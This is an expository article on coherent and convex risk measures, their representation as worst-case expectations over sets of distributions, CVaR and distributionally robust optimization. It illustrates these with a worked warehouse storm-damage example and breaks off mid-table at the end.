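# Risk Aversion as Worst-Case Expectation: The Duality and Its Limits

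## Risk measures and worst-case expectations: the background

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into one number, which people can use to compare gambles, set prices or decide how much money to hold in reserve. The simplest example is the plain average. Someone more cautious might average only the worst few per cent of outcomes, as banks do under current rules to calculate the capital they need against trading losses. Another cautious decision maker might keep the plain average but not assume that the probabilities are right. They would write down several candidate probability distributions, work out the average cost under each, and plan for the highest. Financial mathematicians developed much of the theory of risk measures, while statisticians and operations researchers developed the worst-case method. For a broad class of risk measures, the two methods give the same number.

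### A cost with three outcomes

A random cost, X, is a quantity that someone wants to keep small and whose value depends on what happens. Let X be next year's storm damage to a small warehouse, in thousands of dollars. The owner has a model with three outcomes: no damage, which costs 0 and has probability 0.90; a damaged roof, which costs 10 and has probability 0.09; and a collapse, which costs 100 and has probability 0.01. These probabilities form the nominal distribution, P, on which the owner would plan if nothing cast doubt on it. The expectation of X under P, or mean, is the sum of each cost times its probability:

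E_P[X] = 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.9

More than half of the 1.9 comes from an event with one chance in a hundred, and the mean gives no hint of that. To average the worst 5% instead, rank the outcomes from worst to best and count off 0.05 of probability. The collapse uses up 0.01. The remaining 0.04 has to come from the damaged roof, which has probability 0.09, so less than half of that outcome counts:

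(0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = 1.4 / 0.05 = 28

This number is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of X at tail fraction 0.05, which banking texts call expected shortfall. The middle outcome has to be split to get exactly the worst 5%. The outcomes that cost at least 10 have total probability 0.10 and average 19, while those that cost more than 10 have total probability 0.01 and average 100.

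Now suppose an engineer finds rust in the building's frame and proposes different probabilities, Q. The likelihood ratio of an outcome is its probability under Q divided by its probability under P.

| Outcome | Cost | P | Q | Likelihood ratio Q/P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Damaged roof | 10 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 2 |
| Collapse | 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |

Under Q the mean cost is 0.18 × 10 + 0.10 × 100 = 11.8. Averaging under P gives the same result if each cost is first multiplied by its likelihood ratio: 0.09 × 2 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 × 100 = 11.8. Any nonnegative ratios that average to 1 under P define such a reweighting. An outcome with probability zero under P has no likelihood ratio, because the ratio divides by that probability.

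An ambiguity set is a set of distributions that the decision maker wants to guard against. The expected cost of the storm damage is 1.9 under P and 11.8 under Q, so the worst-case expected cost over the set {P, Q} is 11.8. Which distribution is worst depends on the cost as well as the set. If the owner keeps a repair crew on contract and wastes 5 on wages in every year without damage, the expected waste is 4.5 under P and 3.6 under Q, so P is the worst distribution for that cost.

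### Variable outcomes and doubtful models

Suppose an insurer offers to cover all storm damage for a premium of 5. An owner who looks only at the mean under P, which is 1.9, declines. Two other owners accept. The first believes P but dislikes the spread of outcomes, so she judges the damage by the average of its worst 5%, which is 28. The second doesn't object to spread as such but suspects that the engineer may be right, and accepts because 5 is less than 11.8.

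The two owners behave the same today, but their behaviour would differ if circumstances changed. If a thorough inspection confirmed P, the doubting owner would cancel the policy and the owner who dislikes spread would keep paying. Owning a thousand such warehouses in different places, with independent damage, has the opposite effect. If P is right, the standard deviation of the damage per warehouse falls from about 10.3 for one building to about 0.3 for the average of the thousand, so spread is hardly a reason to insure. An error in P does not average out. If every frame has rust, the company pays about 11.8 per warehouse on all thousand.

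Settling the doubt with data can take a long time. A century without a collapse has probability 0.37 if the yearly chance of collapse is 0.01 and 0.13 if it is 0.02, so such a record is weak evidence for one value over the other. Yet the mean cost is 1.9 with the first value and 2.9 with the second, if the extra probability is taken from the years without damage. Optimization makes the problem worse, because whoever picks the decision with the lowest estimated cost tends to pick one whose cost is underestimated. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) lists several names for this effect from different fields, including the optimizer's curse and overfitting.

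Economists since at least John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight in 1921 have distinguished outcomes with known probabilities (risk) from outcomes whose probabilities are at least partly unknown (ambiguity). The best-known evidence that people treat them differently is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds red and blue balls in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of red in the unknown urn fits that pattern, because preferring the known urn for both bets means giving red and blue each a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and the two must add up to one. Dislike of spread does not explain the pattern either, because every bet pays the same prize or nothing, so under any single distribution the bet more likely to win is better.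 A set of distributions does explain it, because if the unknown urn might hold mostly red or mostly blue balls, the worst-case chance of winning is below one half for either colour. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized this idea in 1989 as maxmin expected utility. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) gives the Ellsberg paradox as its empirical justification for planning against the most adverse distribution.

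A person can both dislike spread and doubt the model. *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) separates these motives within one formula. A collection of equally plausible models represents the ambiguity, and a statistic applied under each model represents the attitude to pure risk. In the warehouse example, let the models be P and Q and the statistic be the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. Under P the statistic is 28. Under Q a collapse has probability 0.10, so the worst 5% consists entirely of collapses and the statistic is 100, which is the value for an owner with both motives.

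A theorem makes the distinction hard to maintain. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible risk measure should have and called measures with those properties coherent. The average of the worst 5% of costs is one example. That paper and a later one by Delbaen showed that a coherent measure, under a mild continuity condition, equals the largest expected cost over some set of distributions. So the owner who believed P and computed 28 also computed a worst-case mean, without naming a second distribution. *Risk-averse optimization under distributional uncertainty with Rockafellian relaxation* (2026) treats as well known that minimizing a coherent risk measure is a worst-case problem of this kind. Whether risk aversion protects against a wrong model depends on which distributions are in the set. The set follows from the choice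 of risk measure, whereas the errors in P come from rust, sparse records or a misread blueprint, and nothing in the theorem ensures that the set covers the errors that actually occur.

### Distributionally robust optimization

The doubting owner's method has a general form. Let x stand for a decision, such as whether to insure, and let 𝒬 be the ambiguity set. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) means choosing the x that minimizes

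max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[cost of x]

Here max means the largest value, or the least upper bound if no single distribution attains it. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place the method between two older ones. If 𝒬 contains only P, the method reduces to stochastic programming, which minimizes the mean under a distribution that the planner takes as known. For the uninsured warehouse, that mean is 1.9. If 𝒬 contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, the worst one puts all its probability on the collapse, and the value is 100. The method is then robust optimization, which ignores probabilities and plans for the worst event. Useful sets lie between these two. A set that is too large can make plans too cautious, and *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) reports that planning for the worst-case mean often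 leads to overly conservative policies.

Statisticians studied sets of distributions around an assumed one before optimization researchers did. In the 1950s George Box studied how statistical methods perform when data depart from the normal distribution, and in 1964 Peter Huber proposed a model in which a fraction 1 − ε of the data comes from the assumed distribution and the remaining ε from an arbitrary one. Even a small contamination can change a mean greatly. With ε = 0.05 and contamination limited to the three warehouse outcomes, the worst mixture puts the whole 5% on collapse and raises the expected cost from 1.9 to 0.95 × 1.9 + 0.05 × 100, or about 6.8. If the contamination can include costs of any size, the expected cost has no upper limit.

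In operations research, the usual starting point is Herbert Scarf's 1958 paper on the newsvendor, a seller who must fix an order before knowing the demand. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order with the best expected profit under the least favourable distribution that has them. From the 1960s onwards, Jitka Dupačová and others extended the approach to sets of distributions defined by other moment and structural conditions. Such sets can include odd distributions. For example, a cost of about 57.4 with probability 0.033, and 0 otherwise, has the same mean and variance as the storm damage, but no roof ever needs repair under it. Partly for this reason, researchers turned in the 2010s to sets that contain all distributions within some distance, called the radius, of a reference distribution, usually the one observed in the data. As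 Kuhn and colleagues explain, the radius can then shrink as data accumulate, and if the reference also approaches the true distribution, the problem turns into the ordinary stochastic program. This models the doubting owner's change of mind after the inspection. The name distributionally robust optimization took hold after Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye used it in 2010.

The financial tradition began with the practical problem of how much capital a bank or trader must hold against a position that may lose money. Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, describe the risk of a position as the amount of money one must add to make it acceptable. Artzner and colleagues examined the rules then in use, including those of American securities regulators and methods based on quantiles, and argued that scenario-based methods are universal for coherent measures. A scenario-based rule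 takes the largest loss over a list of specified cases. The worst case was therefore part of the financial theory from the beginning, although the theory concerned capital rather than doubt about a model.

The quantile was value-at-risk, the smallest level that the loss stays at or below with at least a given probability. For the warehouse the 95% value-at-risk is 10, because the cost is at most 0 with probability 0.90 and at most 10 with probability 0.99. It would still be 10 if a collapse cost 1,000 instead of 100, while the average of the worst 5% would rise from 28 to 208. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for bank regulation, replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall in its market-risk rules to capture tail risk. It estimated that the revised framework as a whole would raise market-risk capital requirements by about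 22% for the median bank. The current rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements, use expected shortfall at the 97.5th percentile, the average of the worst 2.5%. For the warehouse that is (0.01 × 100 + 0.015 × 10) / 0.025 = 46.

### Costs, returns and tail fractions

From here on, X is a cost, so larger is worse, and α is a tail fraction. CVaR at α is the average cost over the worst outcomes with total probability α. At α = 1 it is the mean, and as α approaches zero it approaches the largest possible cost. Papers differ on both conventions.

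Much of the work on sequential decisions uses returns, where larger is better. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, maximizes rewards and points out that switching to costs only reverses the sign of an expectation. For a tail average, the switch also moves the bad end of the distribution to the other side. If the return is R = −X, the worst 5% of returns are the lowest ones, and their average is −28. The worst case over a set of distributions is a minimum for returns and a maximum for costs. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) accordingly describes risk measures as an infimum, the greatest lower bound.

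The symbol α causes more mistakes, because many authors use it for a confidence level. *A Composite Bayesian Risk--Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming* (2026) defines CVaR by integrating the quantiles from α to 1 and dividing by 1 − α. The warehouse's CVaR of 28 therefore corresponds to α = 0.95 in that paper and to α = 0.05 in the tail-fraction convention. A reader who puts 0.05 into the confidence-level formula gets the average of the worst 95% of outcomes, which for the warehouse is 1.9 / 0.95 = 2.

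## The general theorem: every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation

Artzner and colleagues define a coherent risk measure by four axioms, none of which involves probabilities. The axioms only restrict how the risk of one cost relates to the risk of another, yet together they imply that the set of distributions in the worst-case formula exists.

### The four axioms

Write ρ(X) for the risk of X, and let X and Y be two costs that depend on the same uncertain outcome.

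Monotonicity requires that if X ≤ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). If one warehouse never costs more to repair than another, whatever the weather, its owner should not need a larger reserve.

Translation invariance means that ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) + m for every fixed amount m, so a certain bill of 3 adds 3 to the reserve. This axiom puts risk in units of money, so we can read ρ(X) as capital. An owner who sets aside ρ(X) is left with the cost X − ρ(X), whose risk is 0.

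Positive homogeneity requires that ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for every λ ≥ 0. Switching from dollars to cents should change only the units, and someone who owns half a warehouse should bear half its risk. Setting λ = 0 gives ρ(0) = 0.

Subadditivity requires that ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Pooling two costs should not create risk, because at worst both go badly at once. If a regulator's rule broke this axiom, a firm could reduce its required reserve by splitting itself into subsidiaries.

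Positive homogeneity and subadditivity together imply convexity:

ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for λ between 0 and 1

In words, a mixture of two positions is no riskier than the weighted average of their risks. Lists of axioms vary slightly. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (Ang, Sun and Yao, 2018) requires only that a sure cost m has risk m, and translation invariance then follows from subadditivity. Subadditivity gives ρ(X + m) ≤ ρ(X) + m, and applying it to X = (X + m) − m gives ρ(X) ≤ ρ(X + m) − m, so ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) + m.

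### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that there are finitely many outcomes, numbered 1 to n. Then ρ satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a set 𝒬 of probability distributions such that, for every X,

ρ(X) = max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[X]

Exactly one such set, called the risk envelope of ρ, is both closed (it contains its limit points) and convex (it contains every mixture of its members). Ang and colleagues point out that a finite version of the theorem existed long before the term "coherent risk measure", and they cite Peter Huber's 1981 book on robust statistics.

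One direction is easy to check. Suppose ρ is the largest expected cost over the distributions in 𝒬. Each expectation E_Q is monotone, rises by c when a fixed amount c is added to the cost, and scales with the cost when the cost is multiplied by a positive number. Taking the largest of these expectations preserves all three properties. ρ is also subadditive, because the distribution that is worst for X + Y gives X an expected cost of at most ρ(X) and Y an expected cost of at most ρ(Y), so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

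For the other direction, suppose that ρ satisfies the axioms, and write a cost as a list of numbers X = (x₁, …, xₙ), one for each outcome. Fix a particular cost X₀. Because ρ is convex and finite, some plane touches its graph from below at X₀. There are therefore weights w₁, …, wₙ such that, for every X,

ρ(X) ≥ ρ(X₀) + w·(X − X₀), where w·X = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Setting X = 2X₀ makes the left side 2ρ(X₀) by positive homogeneity, so ρ(X₀) ≥ w·X₀. Setting X = 0 gives 0 ≥ ρ(X₀) − w·X₀. Together these give ρ(X₀) = w·X₀, so the original inequality reduces to ρ(X) ≥ w·X for every X.

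Let 𝒬 be the set of all weights w for which ρ(X) ≥ w·X holds for every X. No member of 𝒬 gives X₀ a value above ρ(X₀), and at least one gives exactly ρ(X₀). Since X₀ was arbitrary, ρ(X) is always the largest value of w·X over 𝒬, which makes ρ the support function of 𝒬. The argument so far has used only homogeneity and subadditivity, and the weights could be any numbers.

Monotonicity makes the weights wᵢ non-negative. The cost that is −1 in outcome i and 0 in every other outcome never exceeds 0, so its risk is at most 0. Its value under w is −wᵢ, which is no larger than its risk, so wᵢ ≥ 0.

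Translation invariance makes the weights sum to 1. A certain cost of 1 has risk 1, so the weights sum to at most 1. A certain cost of −1 has risk −1, so minus the sum is at most −1, which means the sum is at least 1. Non-negative weights that sum to 1 are a probability distribution, and w·X is the expected cost under it.

The envelope 𝒬 is the only closed convex set that represents ρ, because a plane can separate such a set from any point outside it. If K is a closed convex set that represents ρ, and Q lies outside K, then some cost has a larger expectation under Q than under any member of K. That expectation exceeds the cost's risk, so Q is not in 𝒬. Sets that are not convex can also represent ρ, because a mixture never has a higher expected cost than the worse of its components. The owner who guards against the two distributions P and Q therefore also guards against every mixture of them.

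For example, let ρ(X) = 0.95 × E_P[X] + 0.05 × (largest value of X). The envelope of the mean contains only P, and the envelope of the largest value contains every distribution on the outcomes. Ang and colleagues show that the envelope of a weighted average of coherent measures is the same weighted average of their envelopes (in infinite settings, sometimes with limit points added). The envelope of ρ is therefore the set of all distributions 0.95P + 0.05Q, with Q arbitrary. This is Huber's contamination set with ε = 0.05, and the warehouse again has risk 6.8. Someone could choose this ρ just to give some weight to the largest loss, without knowing that it is equivalent to a model of bad data.

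### What happens when an axiom fails

Value-at-risk, a quantile of the loss distribution, is monotone, translation-invariant and positively homogeneous, but not subadditive. Suppose each of two independent loans loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing. At the 5% level, the value-at-risk of each loan is 0, because the chance of any loss is below 5%. The probability that at least one loan fails is 1 − 0.96², or 0.0784, so the value-at-risk of the pair is 100. If reserves were set by value-at-risk, a bank holding both loans could avoid the reserve of 100 by putting each loan into its own subsidiary.

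No set of distributions can produce these three numbers. If the worst-case expected loss of each loan were 0, every distribution in the set would give each loan a zero chance of failing, so the pair would have risk 0 too. Value-at-risk can be lower than the expected loss even if P is exactly right, since each loan has an expected loss of 4 and a value-at-risk of 0. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 80 for each loan and 103.2 for the pair, well below the sum of 160.

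The mean plus two standard deviations, by contrast, fails monotonicity but satisfies the other three axioms. For example, a cost of −1 (a gain of 1) with probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise, has mean −0.1 and standard deviation 0.3, so it scores −0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.5. A certain cost of 0 scores 0, so the rule rates a chance of a gain with no risk of loss as worse than a certain cost of 0.

The proof shows where the rule fails. The proof's first step still works, so the score is the largest value of w·X over some set of weights, but the weights that attain 0.5 here are −0.5 on the gain and 1.5 on the other outcome. They sum to 1, but they are not probabilities because one is negative. A smaller multiple of the standard deviation does not help, because a sufficiently unlikely gain still raises the score above 0. Ang and colleagues instead add to the mean a multiple of the upper semideviation, which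 is the root mean square of the amounts by which the cost exceeds its mean (counting 0 when it does not). This measure is coherent for multiples up to 1. For any larger multiple, they find that a small chance of a gain causes the same kind of failure.

Both defects disappear when costs are normally distributed. Föllmer and Weber note that value-at-risk is then the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and that it is convex as long as the tail level is at most one half. A multiple of two corresponds to a tail level of about 2.3%. A firm that tests its risk rule only on normal models won't detect either defect.

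Translation invariance fails for a much older measure, the expected loss with gains counted as zero, E_P[max(X, 0)]. Föllmer and Weber credit the actuary Karl Hattendorff with introducing it in 1868. The measure is the largest value of w·X over all weights w between 0 and the nominal probabilities. These weights can sum to less than 1, so a certain gain of 1 has risk 0 instead of −1.

### A penalty in place of a set

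Positive homogeneity is the most disputed axiom. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, object that a position ten times as large may be more than ten times as risky, because the holder may have trouble selling it. Limits on trading have a similar effect. If a trader may offset losses only up to a fixed amount, what remains after hedging grows faster than the position. Föllmer and Schied therefore drop homogeneity and subadditivity, keep convexity, monotonicity and translation invariance, and call the result a convex measure of risk. David Heath independently stated the same representation for finitely many outcomes.

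In this version every distribution is in play, but each has a penalty c(Q), which may be infinite:

ρ(X) = max over all Q of (E_Q[X] − c(Q))

Suppose the warehouse owner gives P a penalty of 0, the engineer's Q a penalty of 5 and every other probability measure an infinite penalty. Her risk is the larger of 1.9 and 11.8 − 5 = 6.8, so it is 6.8. With these penalties, Q determines her risk only when enough money is at stake. If she owned half the warehouse, the two numbers would be 0.95 and 0.9, and she would plan as if P were right. If she owned two identical warehouses that always suffered the same damage, her risk would be 23.6 − 5 = 18.6, more than twice 6.8.

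Föllmer and Schied prove the theorem by way of the acceptance set, which contains all positions with risk at most 0. Given a position outside that set, they find a plane that separates it from the set, and monotonicity again turns the plane into a probability distribution. The proof also yields the smallest penalty that works:

c(Q) = max over all X of (E_Q[X] − ρ(X))

The penalty of Q is thus the largest amount by which ρ can fall short of the expected cost under Q. If ρ is positively homogeneous, the penalty can only be 0 or infinite, because any shortfall on X becomes ten times as large on 10X. The distributions with penalty 0 then form the envelope, and the formula reduces to the one for coherent measures. With relative entropy as the penalty, the formula gives the logarithm of the expected exponential of the cost.

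### Infinitely many outcomes

With finitely many outcomes, a convex function that is finite everywhere is continuous, so the acceptance set is closed and the separating plane exists. With infinitely many outcomes, the four axioms are not enough. Number the outcomes 1, 2, 3, …, each with positive probability under P, and let ρ(X) be the limit superior of X, the largest value that X comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. This rule satisfies all four axioms. Now let Xₖ be 1 in the first k outcomes and 0 afterwards. Its risk is 0 for every k, but as k grows, Xₖ rises to a sure cost of 1, whose risk is 1.

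An expectation cannot behave like this, because under any probability distribution Q on the outcomes, the expected value of Xₖ rises towards 1. A worst-case expectation would therefore do the same. The only "probabilities" that reproduce the limit superior give zero to each single outcome and 1 to the whole list. They are called finitely additive because their values add up correctly over finitely many events but not over infinitely many. Föllmer and Weber report that, for bounded costs, every convex risk measure is a penalized maximum over finitely additive probabilities.

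The worst case can again be taken over ordinary distributions if ρ meets one further condition, that whenever bounded costs Xₖ rise to a bounded cost X, their risks rise to ρ(X). This is equivalent to the Fatou property, which requires ρ(X) to be no larger than the lower limit of ρ(Xₖ) whenever a uniformly bounded sequence Xₖ converges to X. Delbaen (2000), in *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, extended coherent measures to this setting, and Föllmer and Schied generalized his representation theorem to convex ones. In both results P only determines which events are impossible. The distributions in the envelope give those events probability zero and may otherwise differ from P in any way that ρ allows.

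The worst case may also be a limit that no distribution attains. If outcome k costs 1 − 1/k, the worst-case expectation over all distributions is 1, but each distribution has an expectation below 1. According to Föllmer and Weber, for every bounded cost some distribution attains the worst case exactly when risks also converge for falling sequences, meaning that if costs fall to X, their risks fall to ρ(X).

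### When the risk bounds the true expected cost

Let P* be the true distribution, which the planner does not know. Then

E_P*[X] ≤ ρ(X) for every cost X, exactly when P* lies in the risk envelope

If P* is in the envelope, its expected cost is one of those over which ρ takes the maximum, so ρ(X) is at least the expected cost of X under P*. Conversely, the proof defined the envelope as the set of all weights that satisfy this inequality for every X, so any P* that does so is in the envelope. For a convex measure the guarantee weakens gradually, because the true expected cost exceeds the risk by at most c(P*). If the engineer is right about the warehouse, the owner with a penalty of 5 has a risk of 6.8 and a true expected cost of 11.8, and the difference of 5 is the most the bound allows.

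The words "for every cost" matter because a single cost can satisfy the inequality by luck. Let ρ be the average of the worst 5%, whose envelope contains the distributions under which no outcome is more than 20 times as likely as under P. Suppose the frame is so rusty that the true probability of collapse is 0.25, which is 25 times the nominal value, and there is otherwise no damage. The true expected cost is 25, still below the risk of 28. Now an insurer offers to cover roof damage, but not collapse, for a premium of 6. The remaining cost is 100 in a collapse and 0 otherwise, with risk 20. Adding the premium gives 26, which is less than 28, so the owner buys the policy. Her true expected cost rises from 25 to 31. The original bound held only because ρ overestimated the cost of roof damage by enough to offset its underestimate of the collapse cost, and the policy removed the roof damage.

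The condition is weaker if the planner can choose only from a limited set of costs. Ang and colleagues consider decisions whose costs are linear combinations of a few basic quantities, as is common in robust optimization. They show that the relevant set is then the set of expected values that the envelope allows for those quantities. If the owner could only choose what share of the whole damage to insure, the bound would hold for all her options whenever the true mean damage was at most 28.

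The envelope of a coherent risk measure need not contain the nominal distribution P. For example, the expectation under the engineer's Q is a coherent measure whose envelope contains only Q. It gives 3.6 for the repair crew's wasted wages, although the expected waste under P is 4.5. Ang and colleagues call a measure averse if the risk of every cost that varies is above its nominal mean. With finitely many outcomes, each of positive probability, this holds exactly when the envelope extends beyond P in every direction. Their example of a measure that is not averse has three equally likely outcomes and an envelope made up of all mixtures of P and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), including those two distributions. A cost of −1, 0 or 1 in the three outcomes has expected value 0 under every distribution in the envelope, so its risk is 0, the same as its nominal mean.

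Even if the envelope contains P*, the bound limits only the average loss, so the owner with a risk of 28 still pays 100 if the warehouse collapses.

### Doubt about the model or dislike of tails

Decision theorists reached the same formulas by asking which choices are reasonable. Under the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and of Leonard Savage, a person acts as if minimizing E_P[ℓ(X)], where ℓ converts a cost in money into a degree of harm. If ℓ curves upwards, so that a second loss of 10 hurts more than the first, the person prefers a certain cost to an uncertain one with the same mean. Föllmer and Weber explain that under weaker axioms, a risk measure ρ replaces the expectation, and the person minimizes ρ(ℓ(X)). In Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theory of maxmin expected utility, ρ is coherent. In the variational preferences that Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo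 Rustichini introduced in 2006, ρ is convex, and the penalty is larger for distributions the person takes less seriously.

The axiom behind the set of distributions concerns hedging. Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue from the unknown urn in Ellsberg's experiment. If she tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, her chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion requires that she like this mixture at least as much as either bet, which is a form of convexity. Föllmer and Weber accordingly treat the curvature of ℓ as ordinary risk aversion and the convexity of ρ as aversion to model risk.

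However, a convex ρ does not prove that an owner doubts P, because an owner who believes P and averages the worst 5% of outcomes also has a convex ρ. A single risk value cannot distinguish the two owners, but we can tell them apart by observing several choices between events that are equally likely under P, if some of the events' probabilities are better known than others.

Suppose one cost is 100 if the warehouse collapses, and another is 100 if a fair hundred-sided die shows a 1. Both have probability 0.01 under P. The owner who believes P and averages the worst 5% gives both a risk of 20. The owner who guards against both P and Q, and trusts the die, gives the collapse a risk of 10 and the die a risk of 1. Decision theorists call a person probabilistically sophisticated if she ranks gambles only by their distributions under a single P, as the first owner does and the second does not.

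In *Probabilistic Sophistication and Multiple Priors* (2002), Marinacci showed how little the two attitudes overlap. Suppose a maxmin decision maker is probabilistically sophisticated and all the distributions in her set agree on the probability of at least one event that is neither impossible nor certain. If one can divide any event into parts of any smaller probability, her set contains only P, and she is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

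The reason is simple for costs in money. Suppose the event has probability p under P and probability c under every distribution in the set. The decision maker treats all events with probability p under P alike, whether she pays or gains when they happen, so the highest and lowest probabilities that her set gives to any such event must both equal c. Now suppose the set contains some Q that differs from P. The likelihood ratio of Q to P then varies across outcomes. The outcomes with the highest ratios, with total probability p under P, are together more likely under Q than the outcomes with the lowest ratios and the same total. But both groups must have probability c under Q, so the set can contain only P.

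The owner who averages the worst 5% avoids this conclusion only because no event has the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1, under every distribution in her envelope. If one insists on reading her measure as doubt, she doubts everything to the same degree, including the die. Her risk of 20 for the die is the expected cost under a distribution in which a fair hundred-sided die shows a 1 one time in five.

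## CVaR: the worst case when no outcome can become more than 1/α times likelier

The owner who averages the worst 5% of outcomes guards against every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 (1/0.05) times as likely as it is under P. For a general tail fraction α, the cap is 1/α. The cap follows from the definition of the tail average, provided that the definition handles outcomes that lie only partly inside the tail.

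### Averaging exactly the worst α

If the cost has a smooth distribution, CVaR at tail fraction α is the average of the costs above the value-at-risk (VaR) for confidence level 1 − α. The warehouse has only three possible costs, so it matters whether the average includes costs equal to the VaR. At α = 0.05 the VaR is 10, the average of the costs above 10 is 100, and the average of those at or above 10 is 19.

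Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call these two numbers the upper and lower CVaR and point out that neither measure is coherent. The lower CVaR is not subadditive. For two independent loans that each lose 100 with probability 0.04, each loan has a VaR of 0 and a lower CVaR of 4, but the pair has a lower CVaR of about 102. The upper CVaR is not monotone. If four in every nine roof repairs cost 11 rather than 10, the warehouse costs at least as much as before in every outcome, yet the average of the costs above 10 falls from 100 to 28.8, because it now includes the repairs that cost 11.

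Rockafellar and Uryasev avoid both failures by splitting the outcome at VaR. Damaged roofs fill four fifths of the warehouse's 5% tail, so CVaR is a weighted average of VaR and the upper CVaR:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28

CVaR is the average of VaR over all tail fractions from 0 to α, an equivalent formula that Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, credits to Carlo Acerbi. The warehouse's VaR is 100 for tail fractions below 0.01 and 10 from there up to 0.10, so its average from 0 to 0.05 is again 28. Averaging also removes sudden jumps as the tail fraction changes. If a regulator tightened the tail fraction from 0.011 to 0.009, VaR would jump from 10 to 100, while CVaR would rise from about 92 to 100.

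### A reserve and a charge for overruns

A second formula for CVaR needs no ranking of outcomes. It first appeared in 2000, when Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, proposed it for portfolios, and their 2002 paper extended it to costs with a few discrete values. In terms of the tail fraction it reads

CVaR_α(X) = min over c of ( c + (1/α) × E_P[max(X − c, 0)] )

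We can think of c as a reserve. The owner sets c aside now and pays a penalty of 1/α for each unit of damage that the reserve does not cover. At α = 0.05 the penalty rate is 20. With no reserve, she expects to pay 20 × 1.9 = 38. A reserve of 10 falls short only in a collapse, by 90, so she expects to pay 10 + 20 × 0.01 × 90 = 28 in total. A reserve of 100 covers the damage in every outcome, so the total is 100.

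VaR is always a best reserve. Adding one unit to the reserve costs 1 and saves 1/α times the probability that the damage exceeds the reserve, so it lowers the total as long as that probability is greater than α. If the probability equals α over a range of reserves, all are equally good, and Rockafellar notes that VaR is the lowest. At α = 0.10, for example, any reserve from 0 to 10 gives a total of 19. He adds that statisticians who estimate quantiles had long used an equivalent minimization, but only to find the best c, and had given little attention to the minimum value.

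The formula is useful in practice because it lets a planner minimize over the decision and the reserve at the same time. This joint problem is convex if the cost is convex in the decision. If the cost is linear in the decision and the model has finitely many scenarios, the problem becomes a linear program with one extra variable per scenario, and solving it also gives VaR. CVaR belongs to a wider family, the optimized certainty equivalents, which apply a convex penalty to overruns.

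### Where the cap comes from

Let the outcomes have nominal probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, all positive, and costs x₁, …, xₙ. To average over a tail of size α, we count some share sᵢ of each outcome, between 0 and 1, so that the counted probability p₁s₁ + … + pₙsₙ equals α. The worst tail is the choice of shares with the highest average cost. Now write rᵢ = sᵢ/α. Finding the worst tail becomes a linear program:

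maximize p₁r₁x₁ + … + pₙrₙxₙ

subject to p₁r₁ + … + pₙrₙ = 1 and 0 ≤ rᵢ ≤ 1/α for every i

The numbers rᵢ are nonnegative and average to 1 under P, so they are the likelihood ratios of some distribution Q relative to P. We maximize the expected cost under Q. The upper limit of 1/α on each rᵢ means that the tail cannot count any outcome more than once.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual has a variable c for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 and a variable tᵢ ≥ 0 for the cap on each outcome. It minimizes c + (1/α)(t₁ + … + tₙ), subject to tᵢ ≥ pᵢ(xᵢ − c) for every i. The smallest allowed tᵢ is pᵢ × max(xᵢ − c, 0), and substituting it gives the reserve formula. The tail average, the reserve formula and the worst-case expectation are therefore equal.

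We can check one half of this without any theory of linear programs. For every Q whose ratios r stay within the cap, and every c,

E_Q[X] = c + E_P[r × (X − c)] ≤ c + (1/α) × E_P[max(X − c, 0)]

The inequality becomes an equality if r equals 1/α wherever the cost is above c and 0 wherever it is below c. If c is VaR, some r of this form averages to 1. Ang and colleagues use this argument to prove the result for any cost with finite variance, even when there are infinitely many outcomes.

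An imaginary adversary trying to maximize the owner's expected cost can solve the program greedily. He multiplies the probability of the most expensive outcome by 1/α, then does the same for the next most expensive, and so on until the total probability reaches 1. The last outcome he reaches gets whatever probability is left, and cheaper outcomes get none. No other plan does better, because moving probability from a cheaper outcome to a costlier one that is below its cap raises the expected cost. For the warehouse at α = 0.05, the collapse reaches its cap at 0.01 × 20 = 0.20. The damaged roof gets the remaining 0.80, which is below its cap of 1.80.

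| Outcome | Cost | Nominal probability | Likelihood ratio | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 100 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.20 |
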